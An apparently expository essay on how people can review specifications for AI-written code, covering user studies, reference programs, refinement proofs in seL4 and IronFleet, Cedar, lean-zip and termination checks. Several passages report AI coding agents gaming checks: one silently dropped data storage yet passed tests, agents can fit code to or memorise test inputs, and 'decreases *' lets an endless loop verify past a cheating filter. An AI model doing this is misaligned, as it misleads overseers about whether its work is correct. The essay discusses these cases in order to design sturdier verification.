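If three of six candidates pass a test and three fail, the test scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A test that all six pass scores 0, since the user's approval would eliminate none. Lahiri, who worked on the system, gives the example of finding the shared elements of two lists. The user is asked whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who says no has settled that the result shouldn't contain repeats, without reading any code or logic.

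In the experiment, 15 people each did three short Python tasks. Lahiri's essay describes them as professional developers, but the study's table lists six from industry and nine from academia. Each task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 produced. Participants could read and run the programs, and had to say which one was correct, if any. They did one task with the code alone, one after judging two tests, and one after supplying the expected output for two tests.

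| Help that participants had | Right answers | Average time | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approving or rejecting two tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplying the output of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, and so are the drops in mental effort. The other differences in accuracy and time aren't. Part of the gain comes from the tests removing one or two wrong programs from the list. But a blind guess is right 20% of the time among five programs and 33% among three, so a shorter list alone can't account for accuracy doubling.

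The study had only fifteen participants and three small tasks. The researchers also picked the tests so that each would expose at least one of the faulty programs, which real tests may not do. In a larger evaluation with four language models, they replaced the user with a reference program that never makes a mistake. In that evaluation, TiCoder raised the share of programs that were right on the first try by about 46 percentage points within five questions.

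People do make mistakes, as one of the study's tasks shows. Participants had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues note that if TiCoder had proposed 3, some participants might have approved that too. After one wrong answer, the system discards every correct program, so the researchers recommend letting users skip questions they are unsure about.

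The 84% figure, sometimes taken as evidence that people can review specifications, comes from participants who never saw a formal contract. They judged individual cases and then still had to choose between programs. The result does suggest a better way to present a contract: ask about a case where two plausible contracts differ. For GPT-4's contract for the shared elements, a tool could ask whether an empty list is an acceptable answer for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. Almost anyone would say no. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this approach to build formulas in temporal logic. The user only marks example sequences as allowed or forbidden and answers questions in plain language. The method has not yet been tested on people.

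Hurley and colleagues likewise suggest having a program show reviewers the edge cases that a specification allows. Their participants had to invent examples themselves, which didn't help much. TiCoder chose the example, and the person only had to judge it. This approach is probably better, because people seem to be bad at searching for harmful cases but fairly good at recognising them.

But the examples must be realistic. Dafny can already show a counterexample when a proof fails, but only one of the 14 users Mugnier and colleagues interviewed had used this feature. That user found that some of the counterexamples could never happen, and that it took experience to tell which ones.

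### Whether shorter means easier

The experiments give little support for the view, held by proponents of verified code, that review gets easier because a specification can be much shorter than the program. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study spent more than a minute and a half on a typical postcondition, often a single line, and still missed half of the incorrect ones. In the capture-the-flag study, the number of symbols in a specification ranged from 17 to 49 and had no significant effect on accuracy, although participants were slightly less accurate on longer specifications.

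A line of a contract is also denser than a line of code. A reader can follow code one step at a time with a particular input, as in the table for `Largest`. A line with `forall` covers every input at once, and the reader has to work out which results it allows. Changing `<==>` to `==>` removes half of the requirement, but the line looks almost the same.

Missing requirements are harder to notice in a contract than in code. People can run a program and look at its output, and a shopkeeper who sees a closed account in the customer list will complain. A contract has no output unless someone builds a tool that produces examples from it. A contract that spells out the algorithm in detail offers even less protection. One of the Dafny users warned that when the specification closely resembles the implementation, a bug is just as likely in one as in the other.

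People aren't good at reviewing code either. In the TiCoder study, participants who had only the code chose correctly 40% of the time, even though they could run it. The Python programmers caught 49% of incorrect postconditions, but this doesn't show that contracts are slightly easier to review, because they had to answer yes or no while the TiCoder participants had to pick one program out of five. An experiment could settle the question by planting the same misunderstanding in a program and in its contract, giving each to a different group, and comparing how many people found it and how long they took.

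The strongest argument for reviewing contracts is that a contract can stay the same while the code beneath it changes, and this holds even if contracts are hard to read. Several participants in the Dafny interviews said that verification let them make optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky, such as removing repeated checks on a function's inputs. As long as the contract stayed the same and the proof went through, they knew the behaviour it described hadn't changed.

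Suppose a contract takes an hour to review properly and each change to the code takes ten minutes. Reviewing the contract once then takes as long as reviewing six changes. If an AI agent rewrites a function dozens of times in a day, a team could spend several hours on the contract, with examples and a second reviewer, and still take no longer than it would to review every change.

Lahiri suggests reducing the reading further by having people review class invariants, which are conditions that every operation on a data structure must preserve. For a list that must stay sorted, one invariant covers every function that adds or removes an element. Lahiri argues that a single well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions. No experiment has tested whether people judge invariants more accurately than those contracts. An invariant may also specify little about what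 each operation should do. For example, an "add" function that does nothing still keeps a sorted list sorted.

A stable contract saves review effort only on changes that leave the intended behaviour alone. A new feature needs a new or changed contract, which someone has to review. An error in a stable contract also lasts as long as the contract does. For example, reviewers might approve a contract for finding shared elements without noticing that it allows an empty list even when such elements exist. The first program may still return the right elements, but a later rewrite for speed could drop some of them, and the verifier would accept it without anyone looking at the contract again.

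## Simple reference programs and refinement layers as specifications

A contract has no output for a reviewer to look at, which makes a missing condition hard to notice. One remedy is to write the specification as a program. De Moura suggests that the user and an AI system write a simple, inefficient version together. The AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. Programmers call the simple version a reference implementation. The theorem to prove is

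$$\forall x.\; \mathit{fast}(x) = \mathit{simple}(x)$$

A person reads and tests `simple`, and doesn't have to read `fast`.

A reference program can't be a vacuous specification, because it permits exactly one output for each input. By contrast, GPT-4's contract for finding the shared elements of two arrays accepted the empty list as well as the right answer. If a reference program leaves something out, it returns a wrong answer, which someone may notice by running it on a few inputs.

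### Exponentiation by squaring

The simplest way to compute $x^n$ is to multiply $n$ copies of $x$ together. The Dafny function `Power` below does this. The method `FastPower` gets the same result with far fewer multiplications.

```dafny
function Power(x: int, n: nat): int {
  if n == 0 then 1 else x * Power(x, n - 1)
}

method FastPower(x: int, n: nat) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == Power(x, n)
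{
  r := 1;
  var b, e := x, n;
  while e > 0
    invariant r * Power(b, e) == Power(x, n)
  {
    if e % 2 == 1 { r := r * b; }
    b := b * b;
    e := e / 2;
  }
}
```

The loop squares `b` and halves `e` on every pass, rounding down. If `e` is odd, it first multiplies `r` by `b`. For $n = 13$:

| Moment | `r` | `b` | `e` | $r \cdot b^e$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | $1$ | $x$ | 13 | $x^{13}$ |
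| After one pass | $x$ | $x^2$ | 6 | $x \cdot (x^2)^6 = x^{13}$ |
| After two passes | $x$ | $x^4$ | 3 | $x \cdot (x^4)^3 = x^{13}$ |
| After three passes | $x^5$ | $x^8$ | 1 | $x^5 \cdot x^8 = x^{13}$ |
| After four passes | $x^{13}$ | $x^{16}$ | 0 | $x^{13}$ |

The last column never changes, so the invariant is

$$r \cdot b^e = x^n$$

Each pass of the loop preserves the invariant $r \cdot b^e = x^n$. If $e$ is even, then $b^e = (b^2)^{e/2}$, so squaring $b$ and halving $e$ leaves $b^e$ unchanged. If $e$ is odd, then $b^e = b \cdot (b^2)^{(e-1)/2}$, and the loop multiplies $r$ by the extra factor $b$. When the loop stops, $e$ is 0 and $b^0$ is 1, so $r = x^n$. Dafny also needs a short lemma, omitted here, that `Power(b * b, k)` equals `Power(b, 2 * k)`.

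For an exponent of 1,000, `Power` performs 1,000 multiplications and `FastPower` performs 16. A reviewer can ignore how `FastPower` works and read only the definition of `Power` and the `ensures` line. They can also run `Power(2, 13)` to check that it gives 8,192.

The fast program may use a different algorithm from the reference program. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of ever-larger numbers that can be left after deleting elements. For [3, 1, 2, 5] the answer is 3, from 1, 2 and 5. The reference program tries both taking and skipping each number, so an increasing list of $n$ numbers leads to $2^n$ combinations. An AI agent replaced this with a table, filled in from the end of the list, of the length of the longest increasing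 subsequence that starts at each position. For the example the table is 2, 3, 2, 1, and the answer is its largest entry.

The new program ran more than 4,000 times as fast on the test inputs. Proving it equivalent to the reference was the hard part. The reference keeps track of the rest of the list and the last number taken, while the table is organised by position. The agent had to prove that a table lookup gives the same answer as the reference for every possible rest of the list and last number.

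### Programs that keep data between calls

A function such as `Power` takes an input and returns an output, but most software also stores data, called state, between calls. The simple and fast versions usually store their state differently, so the proof has to connect the two representations.

A queue that holds up to four items can be written in a simple version and a fast version. In the simple version, the state is a list, with items added at the end and removed from the front. This is slow if removing the first item means moving all the others up one place. The fast version keeps the items in an array of four slots and never moves them. It records the slot of the first item in `head` and the number of items in `count`, and when it reaches the last slot it continues at the first.

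| Operation | Array | `head` | `count` | List in the simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [–, –, –, –] | 0 | 0 | [] |
| Add 5 | [5, –, –, –] | 0 | 1 | [5] |
| Add 3 | [5, 3, –, –] | 0 | 2 | [5, 3] |
| Remove (returns 5) | [5, 3, –, –] | 1 | 1 | [3] |
| Add 7 | [5, 3, 7, –] | 1 | 2 | [3, 7] |
| Add 9 | [5, 3, 7, 9] | 1 | 3 | [3, 7, 9] |
| Add 4 | [4, 3, 7, 9] | 1 | 4 | [3, 7, 9, 4] |

After the last step, the array looks nothing like the list. The two still correspond under a rule called an abstraction relation, which determines when a detailed state represents a simple one. Here the list $q$ must have `count` items, and they must satisfy

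$$q[i] = \mathit{array}[(\mathit{head} + i) \bmod 4] \quad \text{for } 0 \le i < \mathit{count}$$

Write $R(a, c)$ for "the detailed state $c$ represents the simple state $a$". The proof then has two parts. The starting states must satisfy $R$, and every step of the detailed program must have a matching step in the simple one:

$$R(a, c) \;\wedge\; c \xrightarrow{\,o\,} c' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \exists a'.\;\; a \xrightarrow{\,o\,} a' \;\wedge\; R(a', c')$$

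The arrow $c \xrightarrow{o} c'$ means that the program can go from state $c$ to state $c'$ while producing output $o$. Forward simulation means that if the two programs correspond and the detailed one takes a step, the simple one can take a step that produces the same output, after which they correspond again. By induction, the simple program could have produced any series of outputs that the detailed program produces, however long it runs. This conclusion is called refinement.

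A reviewer can usually skip $R$ as well as the fast code, because the outputs have to match. Suppose the prover tried to make the proof easier by choosing a relation under which every array represents every list. This relation would pair the list [3] with an array whose first item is 5. Removing an item from each would give different outputs, so the proof of the second condition would fail.

The symbol $\exists$ allows the simple program to have several possible next steps, and the detailed program needs to match only one of them. This lets the specification leave choices open, which the equation $\mathit{fast}(x) = \mathit{simple}(x)$ does not. It also means that refinement works in only one direction, so a detailed program that freezes after its first step still refines the simple program, because it never does anything the simple program couldn't do.

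### Layers in seL4 and IronFleet

If program C refines program B, and B refines A, then C refines A. Developers can therefore divide a difficult proof into stages by writing intermediate versions like B, and a reviewer still reads only A.

The seL4 kernel has three layers, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, formalised in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. The executable specification, which a tool generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, describes how. The bottom layer is the C code. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that picks which thread (running task) gets the processor next, shows how detail accumulates:

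| Layer | How it picks the next thread | Size | Proof that it refines the layer above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | None needed |
| Executable specification | Searches queues in order of priority | 5,700 lines of Haskell, 13,000 in Isabelle | 110,000 lines |
| C code | The same search, with pointers and linked lists | 8,700 lines of C, 15,000 in Isabelle | 55,000 lines |

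The abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation, and more than half as long as the C that a programmer would read. Klein and colleagues argue that it is also quicker to reason about because it uses sets, lists and trees instead of pointers. That seems right, but its 4,900 lines are still a lot to check.

Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months. Proving that the executable layer refines it took eight person-years, and proving that the C code refines the executable layer took less than three. The first proof also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half corrected bugs in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. By the second proof, the C programmers were following a layer whose proof was already complete. The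 team found 144 more defects in the C code, but none was a flaw in an algorithm.

Even with refinement layers, people still need to check the top one. Klein and colleagues concede a cynic's point that the proof shows only that the C code has the same bugs as the specification. The abstract scheduling rule, for example, permits too much, since a kernel could satisfy it by always choosing the idle thread and never running anyone's program. The priority rule that prevents this is in the next layer down.

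Any property that holds after every step of the abstract kernel, whatever choices it makes, also holds for the C code. Klein and colleagues point out that some security properties don't carry over this way, and secrecy is the usual exception. The project later added a formal version of the compiled binary as the bottom layer (Trustworthy Systems, *The L4.verified project*), but people who had already read the abstract specification didn't need to read anything new.

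The gap between the top and bottom layers is larger for software that runs on many computers. *IronFleet*, a 2015 paper by Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues at Microsoft Research, verified two such systems in Dafny. One is a library that keeps copies of a service on several machines, so that the service survives if some of them fail. The other is a key-value store split across machines, which can transfer keys to each other. The top layer describes the store as a single table on one machine, the middle layer describes the messages that the machines exchange, and the bottom layer is the code that each machine runs. Messages can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, but the top layer includes none of this.

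Hawblitzel and colleagues used simulation for the step from the messages to the table, and ordinary preconditions and postconditions for the step from the code to the messages. They also proved liveness, meaning that the system eventually does what clients ask. Refinement alone does not guarantee this, because a store that never answered would still refine the table.

### Comparing Cedar with its model

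Amazon's Cedar keeps the readable reference program but replaces the proof of equivalence with random testing. Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application, for example that interns may not create lists. When a user attempts an action, Cedar allows it if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline et al., 2024) describes how the team modeled this behavior first in Dafny and later in Lean, and wrote the production code separately in ordinary Rust.

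The model has 1,673 lines, about a seventh of the 11,579 lines of Rust code for the same components. The Rust version includes optimisations and helpful error messages that the model leaves out. The team proved several properties of the model in Lean, such as that Cedar denies any request to which a `forbid` rule applies. Every day, a program generates millions of random rules and requests and runs both versions on them. If the answers differ, at least one version needs to change.

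Writing the proofs exposed four bugs. Comparing the model with the Rust code exposed ten more, and random tests of the Rust code alone found another eleven, mostly in components with no model or in how rules are printed and read back. In one case the Lean model was wrong, because it rejected `::`, a valid IPv6 address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and both ways were defensible. The team decided the feature would confuse users and removed it.

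Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, reproduces the method with a function for absolute values. The model is in Dafny, where whole numbers can be any size, and the code under test is in Java, where they have 32 bits. On 1,000 inputs the two disagree once:

| Input | Dafny model | Java code |
|---|---|---|
| −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |

The largest Java `int` is 2,147,483,647, so an `int` can't hold the right answer. Somebody has to decide whether to rule out that input or permit the negative result. Random choice would pick that input about once in four billion tries, so a good test generator has to include extreme values on purpose.

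Cedar's developers had a similar problem: when a program generates rules and requests independently, most of the rules refer to things that don't exist, and the tests exercise little except error handling. The team wrote a generator that first generates a hypothetical application and then rules that fit it. They still list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, Cedar's validator, which checks rules for mistakes before anyone uses them, ran forever on certain inputs. The tests were very unlikely to produce such inputs, and the team found the bug only when they tried to prove that the model always finishes.

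Disselkoen and colleagues decided against proving the Rust code correct because the tools of the time couldn't handle much of Rust's standard library and would have forced programmers to write in an unnatural style. Such proofs now take much less work with AI agents, so the same team might choose differently today. Random testing also suits code written by a careful team better than code written by an AI agent under pressure to pass, since an agent can fit its program to the tests.

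### A reference decoder for lean-zip

The main theorem about lean-zip, the AI-written Lean version of the zlib compression library, leaves out something that a reference program could supply. With the size limit omitted, it is

$$\forall d.\; \mathit{decompress}(\mathit{compress}(d)) = d$$

The theorem relates two programs from the same project to each other. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged satisfy it, and so does a pair that reverses the order of the bytes. Neither pair would produce a file that another copy of zlib could open.

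The data inside a zlib file follows a published format called DEFLATE, so a better specification starts with a simple decoder written from the description of that format. Nayuki's *Simple DEFLATE decompressor* shows what one looks like in ordinary programming languages. It is meant for study, and puts readability ahead of speed. With a Lean version called `ref`, a project could prove two theorems:

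$$\forall d.\; \mathit{ref}(\mathit{compress}(d)) = d \qquad\qquad \forall z.\; \mathit{decompress}(z) = \mathit{ref}(z)$$

The first rules out a compressor that returns its input unchanged, because a decoder that follows the format won't return arbitrary data unchanged. The second requires the fast decompressor to agree with the slow one on every file, including damaged files and files written by other programs. Someone who wants to know what the library does needs to read only the slow decoder, not the compressor.

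Like the round-trip theorem, these two theorems don't require compressed data to be smaller. DEFLATE allows blocks of uncompressed data, and a compressor that wrote nothing else would satisfy both. This freedom is useful because a good compressor has to choose among many valid encodings of the same data, but it means that only measuring the output size can show whether the compressor compresses well.

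According to de Moura, the AI agent that wrote lean-zip began with a readable version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress in February 2026. The readable decoder could serve as the reference once someone has compared it with the published format.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) suggests how to make that comparison. It describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer format. The decoder builds a table of states, each of which stands for a symbol and determines how many bits to read to reach the next state. The format's description includes three sample tables, which became ordinary tests. Language models then proved facts about the table for all valid inputs, including that for any symbol in use and any possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states leads there.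 If there were none, some data would be impossible to encode, and if there were two, the format would waste space.

Several models could prove facts like this in about 20 minutes, but they first had to rewrite the code that builds the table because its loops were hard to reason about. Since the reference program may change in this way, a reviewer needs to read it after the proofs are finished. The decoder is ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program, which doesn't matter in a reference.

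### Optimising against a fixed reference

An agent that has only tests to satisfy may find a shortcut that breaks the program. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the database still passed its tests. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found that 39.5% of the GPU programs an optimisation system had accepted were incorrect.

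If each new version must be proved equivalent to a fixed reference, the agent can change the algorithm, the data layout or anything else, and the verifier rejects any version that could give a different result. A separate benchmark measures whether the new version is faster. Agents optimised lean-zip in a similar way, but the theorem they had to preserve was the round trip. Lorica reports that lean-zip now compresses 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries are still faster, and lean-zip uses more memory.

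Ye and colleagues measured how well this works when existing code is the reference, so no one has to write a specification. They took the 189 reference programs in the VERINA benchmark and asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol for a faster version of each, with a proof that it gives the same results. The agent succeeded on 156. Most gains were small, with a median of 1.12 times the original speed over all 189, but 38 programs became more than twice as fast. The largest speedup, a factor of 128,292, came from replacing a loop that adds up a series of numbers with a formula for the total.

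An agent can also use a shortcut that works only for some inputs. Suppose $f$ is the reference and $g$ is a faster program that is right whenever a condition $P$ holds, for example that a list is already sorted. The agent can then deploy

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } P(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and prove that $h$ equals $f$ on every input. It is therefore safe to show the agent the inputs that the benchmark will time. If the agent tailors the program to them, the program becomes faster on those inputs but can't become wrong on others. With tests as the only check, an agent that sees the inputs can simply store the answers.

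The gains shrink in whole applications. Ye and colleagues had agents translate programs from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean, then optimise 17 of them. The agents found 92 proved improvements, which made the individual functions 1.86 times as fast on average but the applications only 1.12 times as fast, because the applications spent most of their running time elsewhere. In a typical test, the optimised Lean application still took about six times as long as the original, unproved program.

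To close that gap, agents can write the fast version in assembly, a textual form of machine code, and keep the reference in Lean. An attempt from the Zstandard decoder project in July 2026 worked only for tiny functions. In November, Verified Garbage (2026) announced a cryptography library, written entirely by language models, that does this for every algorithm in a popular Python encryption package and for six families of processors. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) had agents write the fastest known program for a children's counting game where players replace multiples of 3 with "Fizz" and multiples of 5 with "Buzz". Any programming student can write a correct version in a few lines. The agents' version is 1,053 lines of assembly that runs on up to 64 threads, and a single Lean theorem covers every byte it prints. In its slowest run it printed 334 gigabytes per second, compared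 with 224 for the best published program by a person.

All these theorems depend on the correctness of whatever the proved code runs on. Gopinathan, for example, found a bug in the Lean runtime, which lean-zip and every other Lean program rely on.

### Drawbacks of a program as the specification

Reference programs are familiar to programmers, who can step through them with an input of their choice. They can also generate expected outputs for testing, as Cedar's model does. That model answers a typical request in 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust code. But a reference program can have bugs, and a fast version proved to match it will have the same ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specification for counting points inside circles was a buggy reference program.

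The risk is greater if the reference is itself a translation. Ye and colleagues produced Lean translations of 40 projects, which passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the original programs pass. Their proofs show that the optimised application matches the translation, so the application also has the translation's mistakes.

A reference program also fixes details that the user doesn't care about. A simple reference for the shared elements of [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] might go through the first array and return [4, 5]. A faster program that goes through the second array returns [5, 4]. The user would accept that result, but the two programs can't be proved equal. Floating-point addition has the same problem because computers round after each step. In most languages, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so an agent that must match the reference exactly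 can't reorder a long sum to make it faster.

The remedy is to require a looser match:

$$\forall x.\; M(\mathit{simple}(x), \mathit{fast}(x))$$

Here $M$ might mean "the same elements in any order" or "within one part in a million". Someone has to write and check $M$, which is itself a logical specification and can be wrong in the usual ways. Alternatively, the reference can leave the choice open, as seL4's abstract scheduler does, and the project then proves refinement instead of equality. Because its scheduler leaves this choice open, seL4's specification permits a kernel that runs only the idle thread.

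A reference may also be no shorter than the code. One repository in the Vero benchmark solves the problem of assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. According to Ye and colleagues, its reference implementation is a 409-line state machine with 38 helper definitions, because it follows a well-known fast algorithm. A reviewer could more easily check a few lines that try every assignment and keep the cheapest, though that program would be too slow for practical use, since 12 workers can be assigned to 12 jobs in 479 million ways.

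A simple reference also makes the proof easier. In five cases from Vero, agents proved all 250 specifications when they could choose their own algorithm, but only 201 when they had to reason about the one supplied. For code such as the shop's delivery-fee calculation, no simpler program exists, so the reference would be a second copy of the code.

When a simpler program exists, a team can combine it with short logical properties, as Cedar's developers did. Their model has 1,673 lines, but the rule that `forbid` overrides `permit` takes one short theorem, which Lean proves about the model. A reviewer who misreads the model's code can still rely on that theorem. Nobody had stated a property about how Cedar reads internet addresses, so the team found the mistake with the address `::` by running the model.

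## Termination, running time and memory use

Random tests of Cedar missed a bug that made its validator run forever on certain inputs. A contract on inputs and outputs can also fail to rule out such a bug, because it restricts only what a program returns, and a program that runs forever returns nothing.

Partial correctness means that if a program finishes, its output satisfies the postcondition. Total correctness means that the program also finishes on every input the precondition allows. Writing $x \to y$ for "the program finishes on input $x$ with output $y$", partial correctness is

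$$\forall x, y.\; P(x) \wedge (x \to y) \Rightarrow Q(x, y)$$

and total correctness adds

$$\forall x.\; P(x) \Rightarrow \exists y.\; (x \to y)$$

A program that never finishes is partially correct under any contract, because no $y$ exists for $Q$ to fail on.

Gobra, a verifier for the Go language, checks only partial correctness unless the programmer asks for more. Its tutorial includes a binary search in which the programmer wrote `low = mid` instead of `low = mid + 1`. A search for 2 in [1, 2, 3] goes like this:

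| Pass | `low` | `high` | `mid` | Element at `mid` | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | `low` becomes 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | `high` becomes 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | `low` stays 1 |

Every later pass repeats the third, so the program runs forever, and Gobra still verifies it.

### Proving that a program finishes

A verifier proves that a loop ends by using a termination measure, a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and can't keep falling forever. Dafny requires one by default and often guesses it. The loop in `Largest` runs while `i < a.Length`, so Dafny tries `a.Length - i`, which takes the values 2, 1, 0 on [5, 3, 7]. In the faulty binary search, the natural measure `high - low` takes the values 3, 2, 1, 1, so a verifier that required it to fall would reject the program.

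Recursive functions need a measure that falls with every call. Sometimes a single number isn't enough, as with the Ackermann function in Dafny's *Termination*:

$$A(m, n) = \begin{cases} n + 1 & \text{if } m = 0 \\ A(m-1,\, 1) & \text{if } m > 0,\; n = 0 \\ A(m-1,\, A(m, n-1)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dafny proves that the Ackermann function $A(m, n)$ always finishes by using the pair $(m, n)$ as its termination measure. The pairs are ordered like words in a dictionary, so $n$ matters only when $m$ is unchanged. In every recursive call, either $m$ falls, or $m$ stays the same and $n$ falls. But $A(4, 2)$ has 19,729 digits, and the function reaches it by adding 1 at a time, so no computer will ever finish the calculation.

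Lean accepts a recursive function if each call works on a smaller part of the input, or if the programmer supplies a measure after `termination_by`. Lean's logic needs this restriction too, because a proof in Lean is a kind of function. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* explains that unrestricted recursion would permit proofs of the form "P is true because P is true".

All three languages have ways to skip the check, and a reviewer can search for them:

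| Language | Construct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `decreases *` on a loop or method | Dafny doesn't try to prove that it finishes |
| Dafny | `{:termination false}` or `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination` | Dafny may miss endless calls between modules |
| Verus | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Code that runs needs no measure |
| Lean | `partial` | The kernel treats the function as a black box, so almost nothing is provable about it |
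| Lean | `partial_fixpoint` | Facts about results are provable without a proof that the function finishes |
| Lean | `unsafe` | Lean lifts its restrictions on recursion |

Some uses of `decreases *`, which tells Dafny not to require a proof of termination, are legitimate. One loop in the Dafny documentation repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Proving that the loop always finishes would prove the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, so the method uses `decreases *`.

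An AI agent could use the same construct to avoid all the work. If the contract of `Largest` also carried `decreases *`, this body would verify:

```dafny
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

A Dafny method that loops forever can verify under any postcondition if it is marked `decreases *`. The fixed filter that Breen and colleagues use against cheating doesn't look for this marking, so their language-model reviewer has to catch it. The marking is hard to hide, though. According to Dafny's *Specifications*, any method that calls a possibly endless method must also carry `decreases *`, so the marking spreads up to the contract that a person reads. The exception is a pair of attributes for calls between modules, which can let Dafny verify a program that never finishes.

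Verus checks termination less strictly for executable code than for definitions used in specifications. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* calls the check on executable code a "lint", a tool that flags likely mistakes, because it assumes that every function the code calls will finish. The check on specification definitions is strict, but they can have a `when` clause. Where the clause is false, the definition's value is unknown, so a contract that relies on it guarantees very little for those inputs.

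### Servers

A web server should keep running, so total correctness is the wrong requirement for its main loop. Its users need every request to get an answer eventually:

$$\forall t.\; \mathit{request}(t) \Rightarrow \exists u \ge t.\; \mathit{answer}(u)$$

Termination is a liveness property, while the requirement that nothing bad ever happens is a safety property. An invariant is enough to prove safety, because a verifier can check whether each step preserves it. *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (2023) points out that liveness concerns endless runs, so a verifier generally can't establish it by checking one step.

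*Shipwright* (2025) also uses a decreasing measure, in this case to prove liveness for a system in which several computers agree on a decision even though some of them may be malicious. For each type of message, the proof counts down the messages still to come. If a computer needs three more votes, the count goes 3, 2, 1, 0, provided each vote arrives.

That proviso has to be an assumption, since no program can force a network to deliver its messages. The Dafny proof of IronFleet's replication library, which copies a service across several machines, guarantees that every client request gets a response. *What's Live?* (2020) lists the assumptions behind this guarantee:

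- A large enough group of machines stays up, and each one runs at regular intervals.
- Their clocks roughly agree.
- The network delivers messages within a fixed time, and no faster than the machines can process them.
- The client keeps resending its request.

These assumptions work like a precondition, and a reviewer has to check them just as carefully. For example, this theorem guarantees nothing to a client that asks only once. Assuming that every request gets processed would come close to assuming the conclusion. The liveness formula also sets no deadline, so a server satisfies it however late it answers, and any deadline has to be a separate requirement.

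Proofs of liveness are much rarer than proofs of safety. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified protocols that let computers reach agreement, attributes this mainly to the assumptions about timing, message delivery and scheduling that such proofs need. *Anvil* (2024) proved liveness for three controllers for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of computers. A controller keeps adjusting a system until it matches a description of the desired state. Some controllers have bugs that leave them stuck after a badly timed failure, and a safety proof wouldn't catch these bugs because a stuck controller does nothing unsafe.

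AI agents can now write such proofs in large numbers. *TLA-Verus* translated specifications from TLA+, a language that engineers use to model distributed systems, and had Claude Opus prove properties of them, including liveness. The agents proved 3,094 of the 5,160 properties that a conventional program had translated into usable form. When a model did the translating, it classified 2,851 of 16,459 properties as unprovable. Such properties often depend on an assumption missing from the specification, for instance one that appears only in a settings file for the testing tool. All these proofs are about models of systems, and the researchers left connecting them to running code for later work.

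### Two ways to compute Fibonacci numbers

Even a proof that a program finishes allows it to be uselessly slow. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, starting from 0 and 1. In Dafny:

```dafny
function Fib(n: nat): nat {
  if n < 2 then n else Fib(n - 1) + Fib(n - 2)
}

method Slow(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == Fib(n)
{ r := Fib(n); }

method Fast(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
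  ensures r == Fib(n)
{
  r := 0;
  var next, i := 1, 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant r == Fib(i) && next == Fib(i + 1)
  {
    r, next, i := next, r + next, i + 1;
  }
}
```

Both methods have the same contract, and Dafny proves that both finish. `Slow` runs the definition directly. Computing `Fib(n)` takes one call plus all the calls needed for `Fib(n - 1)` and `Fib(n - 2)`, which gives

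$$C(n) = 1 + C(n-1) + C(n-2), \qquad C(0) = C(1) = 1$$

The solution is $C(n) = 2\,\mathit{Fib}(n+1) - 1$.

| `n` | Calls made by `Slow` | Loop passes made by `Fast` |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 177 | 10 |
| 20 | 21,891 | 20 |
| 40 | 331,160,281 | 40 |

For `n` = 100, `Slow` would take about 36,000 years at a billion calls a second.

The termination proofs don't show this difference. The recursion's measure, `n`, falls with every call, but it limits only how deeply the calls nest. Each call makes two more, so 40 levels are enough for 331 million calls. The loop's measure, `n - i`, falls by one per pass, so its starting value does limit the number of passes.

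### How fast AI-written verified code runs

Slow programs are often the easiest to verify. `Slow` needs no invariant, so a system that lets a model change the code to make the proof easier, as Bursuc and colleagues' did, can favor programs like it. Most of Breen and colleagues' verified contest programs ran out of time or memory, which suggests that this happens. For easy problems, 32 of 75 programs passed the contest's tests, compared with 6 of 52 for medium problems. Breen and colleagues blame both inefficient algorithms and the slow Python that Dafny generates, but they didn't measure how much each contributed.

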